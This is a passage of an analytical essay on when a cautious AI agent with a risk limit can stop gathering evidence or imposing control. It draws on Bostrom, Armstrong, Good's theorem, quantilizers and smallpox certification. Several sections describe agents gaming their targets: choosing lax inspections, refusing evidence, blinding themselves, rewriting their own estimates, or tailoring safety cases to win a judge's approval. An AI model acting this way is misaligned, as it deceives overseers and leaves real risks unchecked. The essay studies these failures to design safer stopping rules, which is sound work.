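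Irving's argument needs much less evidence than a claim of safety does. If the limit is one in a million over the same period, a person who gives his estimate even a 1 percent chance of being right must put the overall risk at 0.5 percent or more, which is at least 5,000 times the limit. To meet the limit, they would have to give his estimate less than one chance in 500,000 of being right. Such confidence that he is wrong seems hard to justify when the people who study the question disagree. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) also find a lack of stable scientific consensus, which they attribute to how fast the technology changes.

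*Science and speculation* (Cotra, 2026) explains why science might be too slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much warming carbon dioxide would cause, but scientists took roughly another eighty years to reach a consensus, partly because scientific norms admit only certain kinds of evidence. Cotra still thinks these norms are worth keeping, since they let people who began with very different beliefs agree on the facts. She is as worried about AI as many who would relax them, but has some sympathy for the view that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy.

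The opposing case is that measurement is improving. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a combination of fixed tests, monitoring of models in training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour, and explains where each falls short. Hsu and Arnesen's team has begun to track the gap between tests and real use. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) examine real conversations as a complement to written test questions, which models may recognise as tests. Developers could also improve their policies by adopting practices already in use. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median.

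These are real gains, but *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI models are weakening, some of them faster than expected. Better measurement also helps most with misbehaviour that is common enough to count, such as cheating in a third of attempts. It can show that a model is too dangerous to release long before it can show that the chance of a catastrophe is as low as one in a million. Irving seems to be right that no one will be able to confirm that the risk is below so strict a limit in the next few years.

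Whether that is a reason to pause depends on what would be lost by pausing and who would join. Asked on the 80,000 Hours podcast whether a developer should slow down alone, Irving said this was hard, but he thought an agreement among fewer than ten people could be enough.

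## Does a limited goal become an unlimited demand?

The argument for never stopping grew out of writing about the goals of AI systems. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, imagines an extremely capable agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use spare resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each one meets the specification. Each check is worth much less than the one before, but as long as the agent has nothing better to do, it will keep checking and keep acquiring resources for more checks.

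In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom raised the target to a million paperclips and explained the reasoning more fully. John Danaher's summary of the book for IEET, a think tank on ethics and technology, quotes the main step, which is that a sensible agent would "never assign exactly zero probability" to having failed, because it can only go by what it perceives. Bostrom thought it might build a huge computer to search for obscure ways it could have failed. Katja Grace (2014) explains in *Superintelligence 12* that for such an agent, trying to become more certain is always worth more than stopping.

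The answer depends heavily on Bostrom's condition that the agent has nothing better to do. Suppose an agent starts with a 10 percent doubt about its work, halves that doubt with each check that finds no mistake, and can fix any mistake it finds. If it gives up one ten-thousandth of the goal's value with each check, it will stop after nine, because the chance that a tenth check would find a mistake is slightly below one in 10,000. If it gave up 100,000 times less per check, it would stop after 26. So any fixed loss per check, however small, ends the search fairly soon.

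But Bostrom argues that resources will become easier and easier to obtain once machines can copy themselves and spread through space. An agent might then go on improving its safeguards indefinitely, even though each improvement achieves much less than the last.

On the chance reading, the pandemic agent's order concerns a fact about the world, and the agent can always try to become a little surer of that fact. Bostrom's argument applies if the agent's sole goal is to maximize the probability that the limit holds. On the credence and confidence readings, the agent only has to reach a set number.

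An agent can allow for possible faults in its instruments, memory and reasoning without a separate round of checks. Suppose it must be 95 percent sure that it has made a million paperclips. Its counter shows a million, and it gives a 1 percent chance each to a faulty counter, a faulty memory and a mistake in its reasoning. It is still about 97 percent sure, so it can stop. The agent includes any doubt about these figures in the same overall probability, and a series of doubts about doubts usually settles on a definite value.

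According to Danaher, Bostrom objected that even with a 95 percent target, nothing guarantees that the agent will reach it in a way that people would find natural. This is a reasonable worry about how an agent might meet its target, but it doesn't show that the agent can't meet it.

### Agents that settle for enough

A satisficer is an agent that aims to reach a set level rather than get as much as possible. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) gives the example of an agent whose goal is an expected total of nine paperclips. It meets that goal once it is 90 percent sure that it has made ten.

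Armstrong doubts that such agents are safe. A maximiser always takes the option with the highest expected total, while a satisficer sometimes settles for less, so putting a maximiser in charge should produce at least as many paperclips. If the satisficer can rewrite its own program and needs a complicated plan to meet its target, the easiest way may be to turn itself into a maximiser, which would then do the planning.

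A reader called BruceyB supplied an example in which the satisficer has to do this. Sally, whose target is nine paperclips, goes on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she turns them down she gets ten. Sally knows that she would accept the nine, because nine is enough, so her expected total is 8.5 and she misses her target. A maximiser would turn down the nine and get ten, which would raise the expected total to nine, so Sally rewrites herself as a maximiser.

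Sally's trouble comes from making each choice separately. If she could commit to a whole strategy beforehand, she would plan to refuse the nine and wouldn't need to change what she is. Armstrong concludes that a satisficer of this kind already behaves like a maximiser. That seems right for the game show, where only the best strategy reaches the target. But as another reader pointed out, when several strategies reach it, the satisficer can still choose among them by some other rule.

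A bare target doesn't include any such rule, and this seems a more serious problem than the risk of self-modification. Seven careful reviews of a safety argument might bring the risk of a pandemic below one in a million, and so might closing every biology laboratory in the world. The target permits both. A maximiser would prefer the closures if they made a pandemic less likely than the reviews did. A satisficer has no reason to prefer the closures, but it also has no reason to avoid them unless somebody has given it one.

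The wording of a target can also matter. An agent that wants an expected total of at least nine paperclips should be satisfied with a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹. The expected total is then ten, but the agent will almost certainly make none. A risk limit can't go wrong in this way because the catastrophe either happens or doesn't, so no rare and enormous success can make up for likely failure.

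### Seven reviews and a shared flaw

Suppose the pandemic agent has an argument that the world is safe. If the argument is sound, the yearly risk is one in a billion, and if it isn't, the risk is one in 1,000. The agent starts with an argument doubt of 0.1, and each review that finds nothing wrong halves it. With d for the doubt, the overall credence in a pandemic is

(1 − d) × 0.000000001 + d × 0.001

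| Reviews passed | Doubt about the argument | Overall credence in a pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 100 in a million |
| 1 | 5% | 50 in a million |
| 4 | 0.6% | 6.3 in a million |
| 6 | 0.16% | 1.6 in a million |
| 7 | 0.08% | 0.8 in a million |

On the credence reading, the agent meets a limit of one in a million after seven reviews. On the confidence reading, it needs only one review, because it is then 95 percent sure that the risk is one in a billion. Passing an eighth review would reduce its doubt further, but its goal is already met on either reading. The argument fails here because its first premise makes the goal depend on a kind of confirmation that the order didn't ask for.

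Now suppose there is a further 0.002 chance that the argument contains a flaw that every reviewer would miss, perhaps because they all learned the same mistaken biology. This flaw alone contributes

0.002 × 0.001 = 0.000002

or two in a million, which is twice the limit. A thousand more reviews would leave it there. The confidence reading hardly notices the change, since the agent now needs two reviews where one was enough before. On the credence reading, however, no number of reviews will do.

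The agent can still work on the other factor, the risk of a pandemic if the argument is wrong. It has to bring this risk down from one in 1,000 to just below one in 2,000. It might find evidence that the risk was lower than it thought. But if it has already learned all it can about the risk, it has to act to reduce it, for example by stockpiling vaccines, restricting the sale of synthetic DNA or putting inspectors in laboratories.

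At this point the demand for evidence has become a demand for control. The agent doesn't know what the hidden flaw is, so it needs measures that would help whatever the flaw is. Making vaccines quickly would help no matter who had altered the germ or how. Unfortunately, watching everybody might help too. After many reviews, the agent is about 99.8 percent sure that its argument is sound, so it will most likely be restricting people to prevent a danger that doesn't exist.

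Still, the demand is finite. The agent only has to halve a risk, and it can choose how much of that work to do through reviews.

| Reviews passed | Total doubt | Highest allowable risk if the argument is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | about 1 in 102,000 |
| 3 | 1.45% | about 1 in 14,500 |
| 7 | 0.28% | about 1 in 2,800 |
| 10 | 0.21% | about 1 in 2,100 |
| Endless | 0.2% | about 1 in 2,000 |

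The first seven reviews make the demand for control about 37 times looser. All later reviews combined, however many, loosen it further by a factor of less than 1.4. An agent that gives any weight to the resources reviews use should do perhaps seven or ten and then turn to control.

The new measures might fail, but the agent includes that doubt in the calculation like any other. If there is a 10 percent chance that a vaccine programme will do nothing, it has to reduce the risk to about one in 2,250 when it works. If the chance of its doing nothing is one half, the agent needs a second measure, however well the first might otherwise work.

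A limited goal can still require heavy control. Halving the risk might take only a larger stockpile, or it might take police in every laboratory, and we can't tell which from the model.

### Goals without an end

Some goals, however, do create an unlimited demand, and the simplest is certainty. An agent ordered to ensure that no engineered pandemic can happen must reduce its doubt to zero, and it can't get there by repeatedly halving that doubt.

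An order to make a pandemic as unlikely as possible has much the same effect, although it sounds more modest. It sets no level at which the agent may stop, so the agent has a reason to take any action that lowers the risk. As with Bostrom's paperclip agent, only other goals or the drawbacks of acting can hold it back. The unlimited demand in Weitzman's theorem depends on the assumption that the worst losses are infinitely bad, but this one can arise from a danger of ordinary size.

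It is less obvious what a guarantee for all future time requires. If the risk of a pandemic stays at one in a million a year for a million years, the chance of at least one is about 63 percent, and over a long enough time it approaches certainty. Suppose the agent is ordered to keep the *total* risk, over all future years, below one in a million. It could allow half of that in the first year, a quarter in the second, an eighth in the third and so on. The yearly risk would then have to be below about one in a billion by the tenth year and one in a trillion by the twentieth. The agent could choose a gentler schedule, but on any schedule the yearly risk has to shrink towards zero.

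With a yearly limit, by contrast, the agent's work never finishes, because there is a new limit to meet each year, but the amount of work needn't grow, just as a lifeguard's doesn't. It will grow if the danger does. For example, if altering germs becomes easier every year, meeting even a fixed yearly limit may take more and more control, and how much it takes depends on the technology rather than on anybody's doubts.

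In the last case, the limit is lower than any available act can reach. Suppose that even the agent's harshest measures would leave a risk of one in 10,000 if its argument is wrong. With a 0.002 probability of the shared flaw, the agent's overall credence in catastrophe can't fall below about 0.2 in a million, so it can meet a limit of one in a million but not a limit of one in 10 million. If it must keep trying to meet the lower limit, it will behave as if it had been ordered to make the risk as small as possible, because each measure brings it closer but none is enough.

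The agent could not meet Kent's limit for the destruction of the Earth, about one in 10¹⁵ a year, for a simpler reason. That limit is a million times lower than the risk the agent faces even if its safety argument is sound. So whether a limit is a moderate demand depends on what the agent can do, and we can't judge it from the size of the number. An agent may work for a long time before it finds out that its limit is unreachable.

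### What free evidence is worth

Even an agent that has met its limit might keep looking for evidence if doing so used no resources. In 1967 I. J. Good proved that evidence gathered on those terms never lowers the expected value of a decision. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) says Good was trying to answer the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anybody betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if both are correct for the evidence they use. Frank Ramsey had found a similar proof in the 1920s but never published it, and Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931.

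Suppose the pandemic agent must decide whether to close a laboratory. Closing it does 20 units of harm to research. Leaving it open does no harm if the laboratory is safe and 100 units if it is unsafe. The agent thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it is unsafe. The expected harm is 10 units if the laboratory stays open and 20 if it closes, so the agent leaves it open.

If the agent can get a free inspection that always reveals whether the laboratory is safe, the expected harm falls from 10 units to 2. Nine times out of ten, the laboratory will be safe and the agent will leave it open, causing no harm. One time in ten, it will be unsafe and the agent will close it, causing 20 units of harm. An inspection that missed half of all unsafe laboratories would still lower the expected harm to 6 units.

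The proof is short. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, explains it as a comparison between the maximum of an average and the average of the maxima. Let the possible results of the inspection be E₁, E₂ and so on, let the available acts be A₁, A₂ and so on, and let V(A | E) be the expected value of act A given result E. An agent that chooses now has to pick one act for all the results, while an agent that waits can pick the best act for each. So

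max over A of Σ P(E) V(A | E) ≤ Σ P(E) [max over A of V(A | E)]

where both sums run over the possible results. The two sides are equal when the same act is best whatever the inspection finds. Suppose an inspection could only move the agent's doubt about the laboratory from 10 percent to 8 or 12 percent. The expected harm of leaving it open would then be 8 or 12 units, and both are less than 20, so the agent would leave it open in either case. The inspection is worth nothing to it.

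The argument for never stopping requires a much stronger claim than this, namely that every further act is worth doing while some doubt remains. Good's theorem gives an agent a positive reason to look only when the result might change what it does. Bostrom makes the same point in a footnote, where he says that information has no value for you if it will never affect any of your decisions. He also notes that the proof assumes that an agent doesn't value knowledge for its own sake.

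Gathering the evidence must also take no resources and leave the world as it was. In a film that Skyrms describes in *The Value of Knowledge*, Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment, but he lights it beforehand to make sure it's dry, which uses it up. In a milder example from Pruss (2026), starting a car to test it uses up some of its fuel. The pandemic agent might want to know whether a particular virus could be altered to spread between people, and the most direct way to find out is to alter it, which could start the pandemic.

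Most of the agent's other evidence isn't free either, because somebody has to put up with being watched. An agent that can't settle on exact probabilities may be a real exception to Good's theorem, although Wheeler describes a traditional view that every apparent exception involves a hidden drawback of learning. In *Can free evidence be bad?*, Bradley and Steele (2016) show that the theorem doesn't carry over to such agents under the existing theories of how they should decide. Few people have exact probabilities for a pandemic, so for most people even the case for free evidence is less secure than Good's proof suggests.

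### Hoping to be reassured

Evidence is often worth having, but an agent can't expect it to be reassuring on average. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, derives this from the ordinary rules of probability. The agent's current credence must equal the average of its possible later credences, weighted by how likely each one is. If the agent expects its credence to rise on average, it should raise it now.

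The seven reviews show how this works. Before the first one, the agent's credence in a pandemic is 100 in a million. There is about a 90 percent chance that the argument will pass all seven, which brings the credence down to 0.8 in a million. There is about a 10 percent chance that some review will find a real flaw, and then the credence rises to 1,000 in a million. The average is

(0.9007 × 0.8) + (0.0993 × 1,000) ≈ 100

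in a million, just as before. So the agent can be fairly confident that the reviews will reassure it, and even that they will bring it below the limit, while its average credence doesn't change at all. A very likely improvement balances an unlikely but much larger setback.

The agent can expect, on average, to get closer to the truth, whichever way the truth lies. *The Principle of Predicted Improvement* (2019), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses this companion result. Before the reviews, the agent gives a 90 percent chance that the argument is sound and a 10 percent chance that it is flawed, so its expected credence in whichever is true is 0.9² + 0.1², or 82 percent. After seven reviews, this average is about 99.9 percent.

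An agent that breaks the rule about averages might never stop checking. Yudkowsky recalls Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described how their accusers reasoned. The accusers took a bad life as proof of a woman's guilt, but they also took a good life as proof, because they said witches try to appear virtuous. An agent might likewise treat a badly run laboratory as a sign of danger and a spotless one as a sign that somebody is hiding something. Whatever an inspection found, the agent would then want another. Loosening the limit wouldn't help, because the fault would lie in how the agent learns.

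Control, unlike evidence, can lower the agent's credence on average. If an agent must lower its credence and lucky findings can no longer lower it, the agent will turn to control for that reason alone, even while it still has things to learn.

### When the target is a credence

The credence and confidence readings give the agent a stopping point, but they can also give it a bad incentive to avoid evidence. Suppose it has passed seven reviews, there is no shared flaw, and its credence is 0.8 in a million. It is then offered a free eighth review. The review will almost certainly pass and halve a credence that is already low enough, but there is about a one in 2,600 chance that it will find a flaw and raise the credence to one in 1,000.

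If the agent's goal is to keep its own credence below the limit, the eighth review can only do harm, so it should refuse. An agent that wanted to prevent pandemics would accept, because it could act on any flaw the review found. Good's theorem doesn't rule out the refusal, because the theorem assumes that learning something doesn't change the value of the outcomes. Schwarz gives an innocent case where it does. Someone about to read a crime novel for the suspense is better off without a summary that names the villain. The agent that refuses the review is in the reader's position, except that other people will suffer if the agent is wrong.

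An agent that hasn't reached its target yet can choose tests for how often they produce the desired number. Suppose it is 90 percent confident that the limit holds and needs to be 95 percent confident. A thorough inspection would reveal the truth, so there is a 90 percent chance that the agent would reach its target. Now consider a lax inspection that passes every safe world and also 47 percent of the unsafe ones. It would give a pass about 94.7 percent of the time, and after a pass the agent's confidence would be

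0.9 / 0.947 ≈ 0.95

which is just enough. Judged by its chance of reaching the target, the agent should prefer the inspection that overlooks nearly half of the dangers.

The agent would not be deceiving anyone, including itself, since it updates correctly on whatever the inspection shows. Salow, in *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, argues that nobody can deliberately bias an inquiry towards something they would like to believe. The lax inspection is consistent with this, because the agent's confidence, averaged over the possible results, is still 90 percent. But a threshold counts only whether the agent's confidence is high enough, not how far short it falls. The agent therefore gains from an inspection that usually leaves its confidence barely high enough, even if it occasionally leaves it far too low.

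Organisations can distort evidence more crudely, because they consist of people with different beliefs. An agency that must report a credence below one in a million can ask its most optimistic analyst for the official figure, or stop funding the team that keeps finding problems. The thousandfold gap between the Shuttle managers' estimate and the engineers' shows how much the choice of analyst can matter. Danaher recounts Bostrom's example of an agent that seeks a high reward signal and seizes control of the signal. Similarly, an AI system that could alter its own program, and whose goal was a low number in its own calculations, could change the number directly.

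Armstrong reached a similar conclusion when he tried to design a satisficer that would stay satisfied. He wrote in reply to a reader that an agent that must never let its expected result fall below the target will blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reaches the target, because then no bad news can arrive. A pandemic agent of this kind would keep its credence below one in a million while new laboratories opened and the real risk rose. On the chance reading, it would gain nothing by blinding itself, since that doesn't change what happens in the laboratories. But an agent that cares only about the chance never finishes checking.

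## What would let a cautious agent stop?

An agent that cares about the real risk, not just its own estimate, needs a stopping rule that tells it when to stop looking for evidence or working on its goal. Decision theorists and AI researchers have proposed several. Most would make the pandemic agent stop at some point, though not always a sensible one.

### When evidence costs more than it is worth

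Good's theorem says that free evidence never makes a decision worse on average. If evidence has a price, the agent also needs to know how much better it makes the decision. The value of information is the expected result of deciding with the evidence minus the expected result of deciding without it. For evidence that would remove all uncertainty, this is

Σ p(s) [max over a of V(a, s)] − max over a of [Σ p(s) V(a, s)]

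where p(s) is the probability that the world is in state s, and V(a, s) is the result of act a in that state.

Canessa, Guillera-Arroita and colleagues (2015), in *When do we need more data?*, work through an example about a threatened frog. A protected area holds 100 frogs, and its managers could move 50 of them to a new site. If they do, there will be 135 frogs after ten years if the site is free of a deadly fungus, and 55 if it isn't. The managers think the two are equally likely. Moving the frogs would leave 95 on average, so they should do nothing and keep their 100. If they could find out for certain whether the fungus is there, they would end up with 135 frogs half of the time and 100 the other half, or 117.5 on average. That is 17.5 more than they would have by doing nothing, so no evidence about the fungus can be worth more than 17.5 frogs.

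The available test misses the fungus 27 percent of the time and gives a false alarm 6 percent of the time, which makes it worth about 10.4 frogs. But if the managers had initially put the chance that the fungus was there below about 6 percent or above about 75 percent, the test would have been worth nothing, because neither result would have changed what they did. They could then have skipped the test while still unsure whether the fungus was there.

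But looking only one test ahead can make people stop too soon. Suppose the first test finds the fungus, which makes the managers 92 percent sure of it. One more test could not change their decision, but three negative results could. If the tests err independently, the three tests together are worth about 1.4 frogs. To be sure of stopping at the right time, the managers would have to consider every possible series of tests. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (2013), in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, call the exact calculation intractable and offer an approximation for long series.

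In practice, an agent following the rule should often stop. Holden, Akinlotan and colleagues (2024) report in *Why shouldn't I collect more data?* that such analyses often show more data would hardly improve a decision. *When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026) derives a similar rule for experiments that run in several rounds. Under this second rule, weaker evidence is enough to stop when further data are more expensive or fewer rounds remain.

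The pandemic agent has more at stake than a few dozen frogs. Suppose a pandemic would do $10 trillion of harm and each review of the agent's safety argument costs $10 million. As before, the agent starts with a 10 percent doubt, each review that finds nothing wrong halves it, and the yearly risk is one in 1,000 if the argument is wrong. The first review has about a one in 20 chance of finding a flaw, and the agent could then remove the risk. So the review is worth about

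0.05 × 0.001 × $10 trillion = $500 million

Each review is worth half as much as the one before, and the agent stops after six. If a pandemic did a thousand times as much harm, the agent would stop after 16.

Large stakes delay stopping much longer when evidence comes slowly. Suppose the agent first tries a new technique in only a few laboratories. After n years without trouble, the expected harm from releasing it more widely is D/n, where D is proportional to the stakes, and each year of delay adds a loss of k. The total, kn + D/n, is lowest when n is √(D/k), so raising the stakes a thousandfold makes the best trial about 32 times as long.

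If the stakes are infinite, a cautious agent will keep looking for evidence at any finite cost, as long as that evidence might change what it does. Anthony Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, notes that published values for preventing a global catastrophe range from $10 billion to infinity. He avoids choosing among these values by comparing how much risk each measure removes per dollar. His deliberately simple example compares spending $7.5 billion to track and deflect asteroids with spending $1.8 trillion on a stockpile that could feed everyone for a year after an impact or a nuclear war. In this example, perfect information about the risks and the measures would be worth about $2 billion.

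So research can have a finite price even when nobody can put a price on the catastrophe. But Barrett's method only determines which measure to buy first. Buying stops when the money runs out or the risk reaches a target, and in the second case the agent again has to know whether the risk has reached the target.

Calculating the value of information also requires a list of what might be true. Bennett et al. (2018), who apply the method to ecology, say it can't account for the chance that monitoring will reveal a threat nobody knew about. When the remaining doubt comes from a flaw that every reviewer would miss, the rule ends the reviews even though the risk may still be above the limit.

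### Ignoring the smallest risks

Under another rule, the agent treats any probability below some level as zero, however bad the outcome. Philosophers have defended this rule mainly because of cases like Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger asks for money and promises to repay it, by magic, with a thousand quadrillion happy days. The promise is almost certainly false, but the reward is so large that someone who multiplies its value by its probability should apparently pay. Bradley Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that people who reason this way can, with high probability, end up poor and close to death for no good reason.

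*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) collects some suggestions for where the level should be. In the eighteenth century the Comte de Buffon proposed one in 10,000, his estimate of the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, a chance that reasonable people ignore. Monton sets his own level at about one in 2 quadrillion, because he would ignore the chance that a fair coin falls tails 50 times in a row.

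Buffon's level would let the pandemic agent ignore a yearly risk almost a hundred times its limit. Under Monton's level, the agent couldn't ignore the risk even if its safety argument were sound, because the risk would still be one in a billion, about two million times his level. Monton thinks that each person has to choose their own level, and an agent that may do so can stop whenever it likes.

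A worse problem is that anyone can split a risk into parts small enough to ignore. Suppose the agent ignores risks below one in a million, and the world has 5,000 laboratories, each with a one in 2 million yearly chance of starting a pandemic. Each laboratory falls below the limit, but together they carry a yearly risk of about one in 400, which is 2,500 times the limit. If some laboratories were above the limit, the agent could lower their figures by considering each month separately.

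Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, turn this into a dilemma. If each district judges its own share of a risk, all of them may ignore it even though somebody in the country is almost certain to die. If someone judges the risk as a whole, they have to include everyone it will ever affect and any other risks people will add later, which nobody can work out, even though the rule was supposed to save effort.

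Lundgren and Stefánsson also describe a committee choosing between two paints for a playground. The paints are identical except that one carries a tiny risk of cancer. The rule treats them as equally good, which is plainly wrong. A defender of the rule could use tiny risks to break ties, but Kosonen shows that even this version sometimes fails to prefer an option that is at least as good in every case and better in some.

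An agent who ignores chances below the level can overlook remedies as well as risks. In one of Kosonen's examples, an asteroid is heading for the Earth, and many defence systems each have a tiny chance of stopping it. If enough of them fire, one will probably succeed. But each crew's chance of making the difference is below the level, so nobody fires. The crews would do better to judge their choices together, as Monton recommends for similar choices one person makes over time. This seems the right repair, but somebody has to decide which choices to group. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that such rules will always give different advice depending on how people describe the possibilities.

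In *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, Smith would ignore outcomes that are abnormal enough, rather than improbable enough. Smith also answers objections that Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023) raise in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* Smith's proposal doesn't help with a risk limit, because a pandemic counts towards the limit even if its cause is abnormal.

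Rejecting the rule has drawbacks too. Beckstead and Thomas argue in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory has one of three problems. It may be reckless, so that a tiny chance of an enormous reward outweighs almost anything. It may be timid, so that a slightly lower chance of getting a reward sometimes outweighs a vast increase in its size. Or it may rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

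An agent with a risk limit has less need to choose than Pascal does, because every catastrophe counts equally toward its limit. Lundgren and Stefánsson distinguish accepting a risk from leaving it out of the decision. A limit sets how much risk to accept, and to check that it is within the limit, the agent has to add up small risks, including those that look negligible alone.

### Counting the risks of control

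So far the agent has weighed further work against money and delay, but the work can also cause disasters. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 came from a scientist at the army's own biodefence laboratory. An agent that hires more inspectors gives more people access to dangerous germs, and a thief could use a central register of those germs to find them.

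Suppose the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic from ordinary laboratory work is 3.2 in a million. Each new round of controls halves this chance but also adds a risk of 0.15 in a million through the people and records the round involves.

| Rounds of control | Risk from laboratories (in a million) | Risk from the controls (in a million) | Total (in a million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 0 | 3.2 |
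| 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 7 | 0.025 | 1.05 | 1.075 |

The agent meets its limit of one in a million after three rounds, and the total risk is lowest after four. The fifth round reduces the risk from laboratories, but it adds more risk than it removes. After seven rounds the agent is over its limit again. If it counted only the risk from laboratories, it would think it was 40 times below the limit.

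Higher stakes don't justify more rounds, because a pandemic that an inspector starts is as bad as any other. Four rounds are best whether a pandemic would kill a million people or everyone. Even someone who thinks a catastrophe is infinitely bad and would spend any amount to prevent it has a reason not to order the fifth round.

However, the agent will count only the harms named in its order. Suppose that a system for watching every biologist in the world would lower the risk of a pandemic by one in a million each year, but have a one in 100,000 chance each year of helping somebody seize power permanently. An agent with only a pandemic limit would install it. Whoever writes the order has to widen the definition of catastrophe or set a second limit for the dangers of control.

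Those dangers are also hard to estimate, and an error in the estimate changes when the agent stops. If the agent thought each round added only 0.01 in a million, it would carry on for eight rounds. If the true figure were 0.15, the total would be about 1.2 in a million.

### Agents that don't press on

Some AI researchers would rather build a different kind of agent. The best-known design is Jessica Taylor's quantilizer. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, illustrates the danger of maximising with a program that has to make money on the stock market and whose goal takes no account of whether it causes a crash. A maximiser looks for the most profitable plan, which may well be terrible. A quantilizer starts from a range of ordinary plans, such as those people in its position might try, ranks them by how well they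 serve its goal, and picks one at random from the best fraction, say the top 1 percent.

Picking a plan at random from the best fraction q of ordinary plans multiplies the chance of disaster by at most 1/q. Suppose one ordinary plan in a million would be a disaster. In the worst case, all the disastrous plans are in the top 1 percent, and a random pick from that group is a disaster one time in 10,000.

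For the pandemic agent, ordinary plans might include hiring inspectors and stockpiling vaccines, but very few would involve closing every laboratory in the world. The agent picks a plan and carries it out without looking for a better one, so the demand ends. But the plan may not meet the limit. If only one ordinary plan in 10,000 would meet it, a plan picked from the top 1 percent has about a 1 percent chance of doing so. Picking from the top ten-thousandth would solve this, but it could make a disaster 10,000 times as likely as it is among ordinary plans.

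The protection also depends on knowing how rare disasters are among ordinary plans. To keep the chance of picking a disastrous plan below one in a million while choosing from the top 1 percent, disasters have to be rarer than one in 100 million among ordinary plans. That is at least as hard to confirm as the original limit. The risk accumulates if the agent picks repeatedly, and one of the ordinary plans might be to hand the problem to a more powerful program that is not a quantilizer.

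Armstrong, who had argued that a satisficer might turn itself into a maximiser, tried to define a harmless satisficer in *Defining a limited satisficer*. He judged it by how much it would matter to powerful agents with other goals. They should gain little from reprogramming it or trading with it, and its existence should hardly affect what they can achieve. It also shouldn't effectively resist an agent that is working against its goal. This last condition would prevent a struggle between powerful machines, but it would also keep the pandemic agent from effectively resisting a terrorist who wants to cause a pandemic.

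A reader suggested a simpler version that considers plans roughly in order of effort and side effects and takes the first one that is good enough. To adjust the light in a room, it would consider moving the curtains long before launching a satellite to block the sun. Another reader pointed out that a harmful plan may take hardly any more effort than a harmless one. A program that accepts any plan for making ten paperclips might accept one that also kills everybody, if it found that plan first. So somebody still has to specify which side effects count and how much.

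People can also limit the task itself. Instead of a risk limit, they might give the agent one year, 200 inspectors and no power to change the law, and tell it to lower the risk as far as it can. Its work then ends on a fixed date, even if the risk is still above one in a million or the agent can't tell. But a deadline doesn't prevent harm before that date, and the agent may spend its year on measures that nobody can undo. A well-designed limit on the agent's effects would rule out such measures, but a crude one might also rule out success, because preventing a pandemic changes the lives of millions of people.

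### Letting someone else decide

Under all of these rules, the agent itself judges when it has done enough. An outside judge, such as a regulator or a panel of scientists, could decide instead. The agent's task would then be to prepare a safety case, submit it and accept the answer. It could stop while still in doubt, because its task would no longer include removing the doubt.

The judge, however, has no better evidence than the agent and also needs to know when to stop asking for more, so the judge now faces the regress. A second judge could check the first but might make the same mistake.

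A judge can have the authority, which the agent lacks, to change the requirement. The regulators of Sizewell B accepted a looser limit for its software once they had looked at the whole plant. A judge can likewise decide that the remaining risk from laboratories doesn't justify watching everyone who works in them. This gives the agent an order it can finish, though it doesn't confirm that the risk is below the original limit.

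The arrangement works less well if the agent's goal is to win approval. Suppose the judge wrongly approves 5 percent of unsafe cases, and the agent may submit a new version after every refusal. If the judge's mistakes are independent, an unsafe case is more likely than not to win approval within 14 attempts. An agent that understands the judge well can improve these odds by writing whatever the judge finds convincing. Limiting the number of attempts reduces the risk from repeated submissions, but it doesn't prevent the agent from tailoring its case to the judge.

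Judges have incentives too. If people blame a regulator for every approval that goes wrong but never for a refusal, the regulator's safest course is always to ask for another study. The agent would then face the same endless demand for evidence as before, but from the judge instead of from itself. To prevent this, somebody has to tell the judge how much evidence is enough, as regulators' rules of reasonable effort try to do.

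## How have institutions decided that a danger was absent?

Several public bodies have had to decide how much evidence is enough to show that a danger is absent. Some reached an answer that almost everyone accepted, while others kept asking for more evidence.

### Two years without smallpox

On 8 May 1980 the World Health Assembly of the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the world free of smallpox, although nobody had examined everyone on Earth. According to *The Certification of Eradication*, a chapter in a history of the campaign, a country could be certified free of smallpox once two years had passed since its last known case, if its health workers were searching well enough to have found any others.

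The rule suited smallpox because the disease passes directly from person to person, no animal carries it, and people who catch it without looking ill are rare and don't pass it on. It could therefore survive unnoticed only through an unbroken chain of visibly sick people, and a chain that lasted for years would need many hundreds of them. If health workers had just a 5 percent independent chance of noticing each of 300 patients, the chance of missing all 300 would be about one in 5 million.

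Experience also supported the rule. Where surveillance was reasonably good, health workers could find any remaining pockets of disease within 12 months, and the WHO's experts allowed two years. In Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria, outbreaks turned up 10 to 34 weeks after staff thought they had stopped the disease, well within that limit. The exact figure was still arbitrary. A scientific group had adopted it in 1967 without much discussion, and an earlier WHO definition had used three years, probably because the malaria programme did. After the campaign succeeded in India, staff thought one year would be enough but kept to two.

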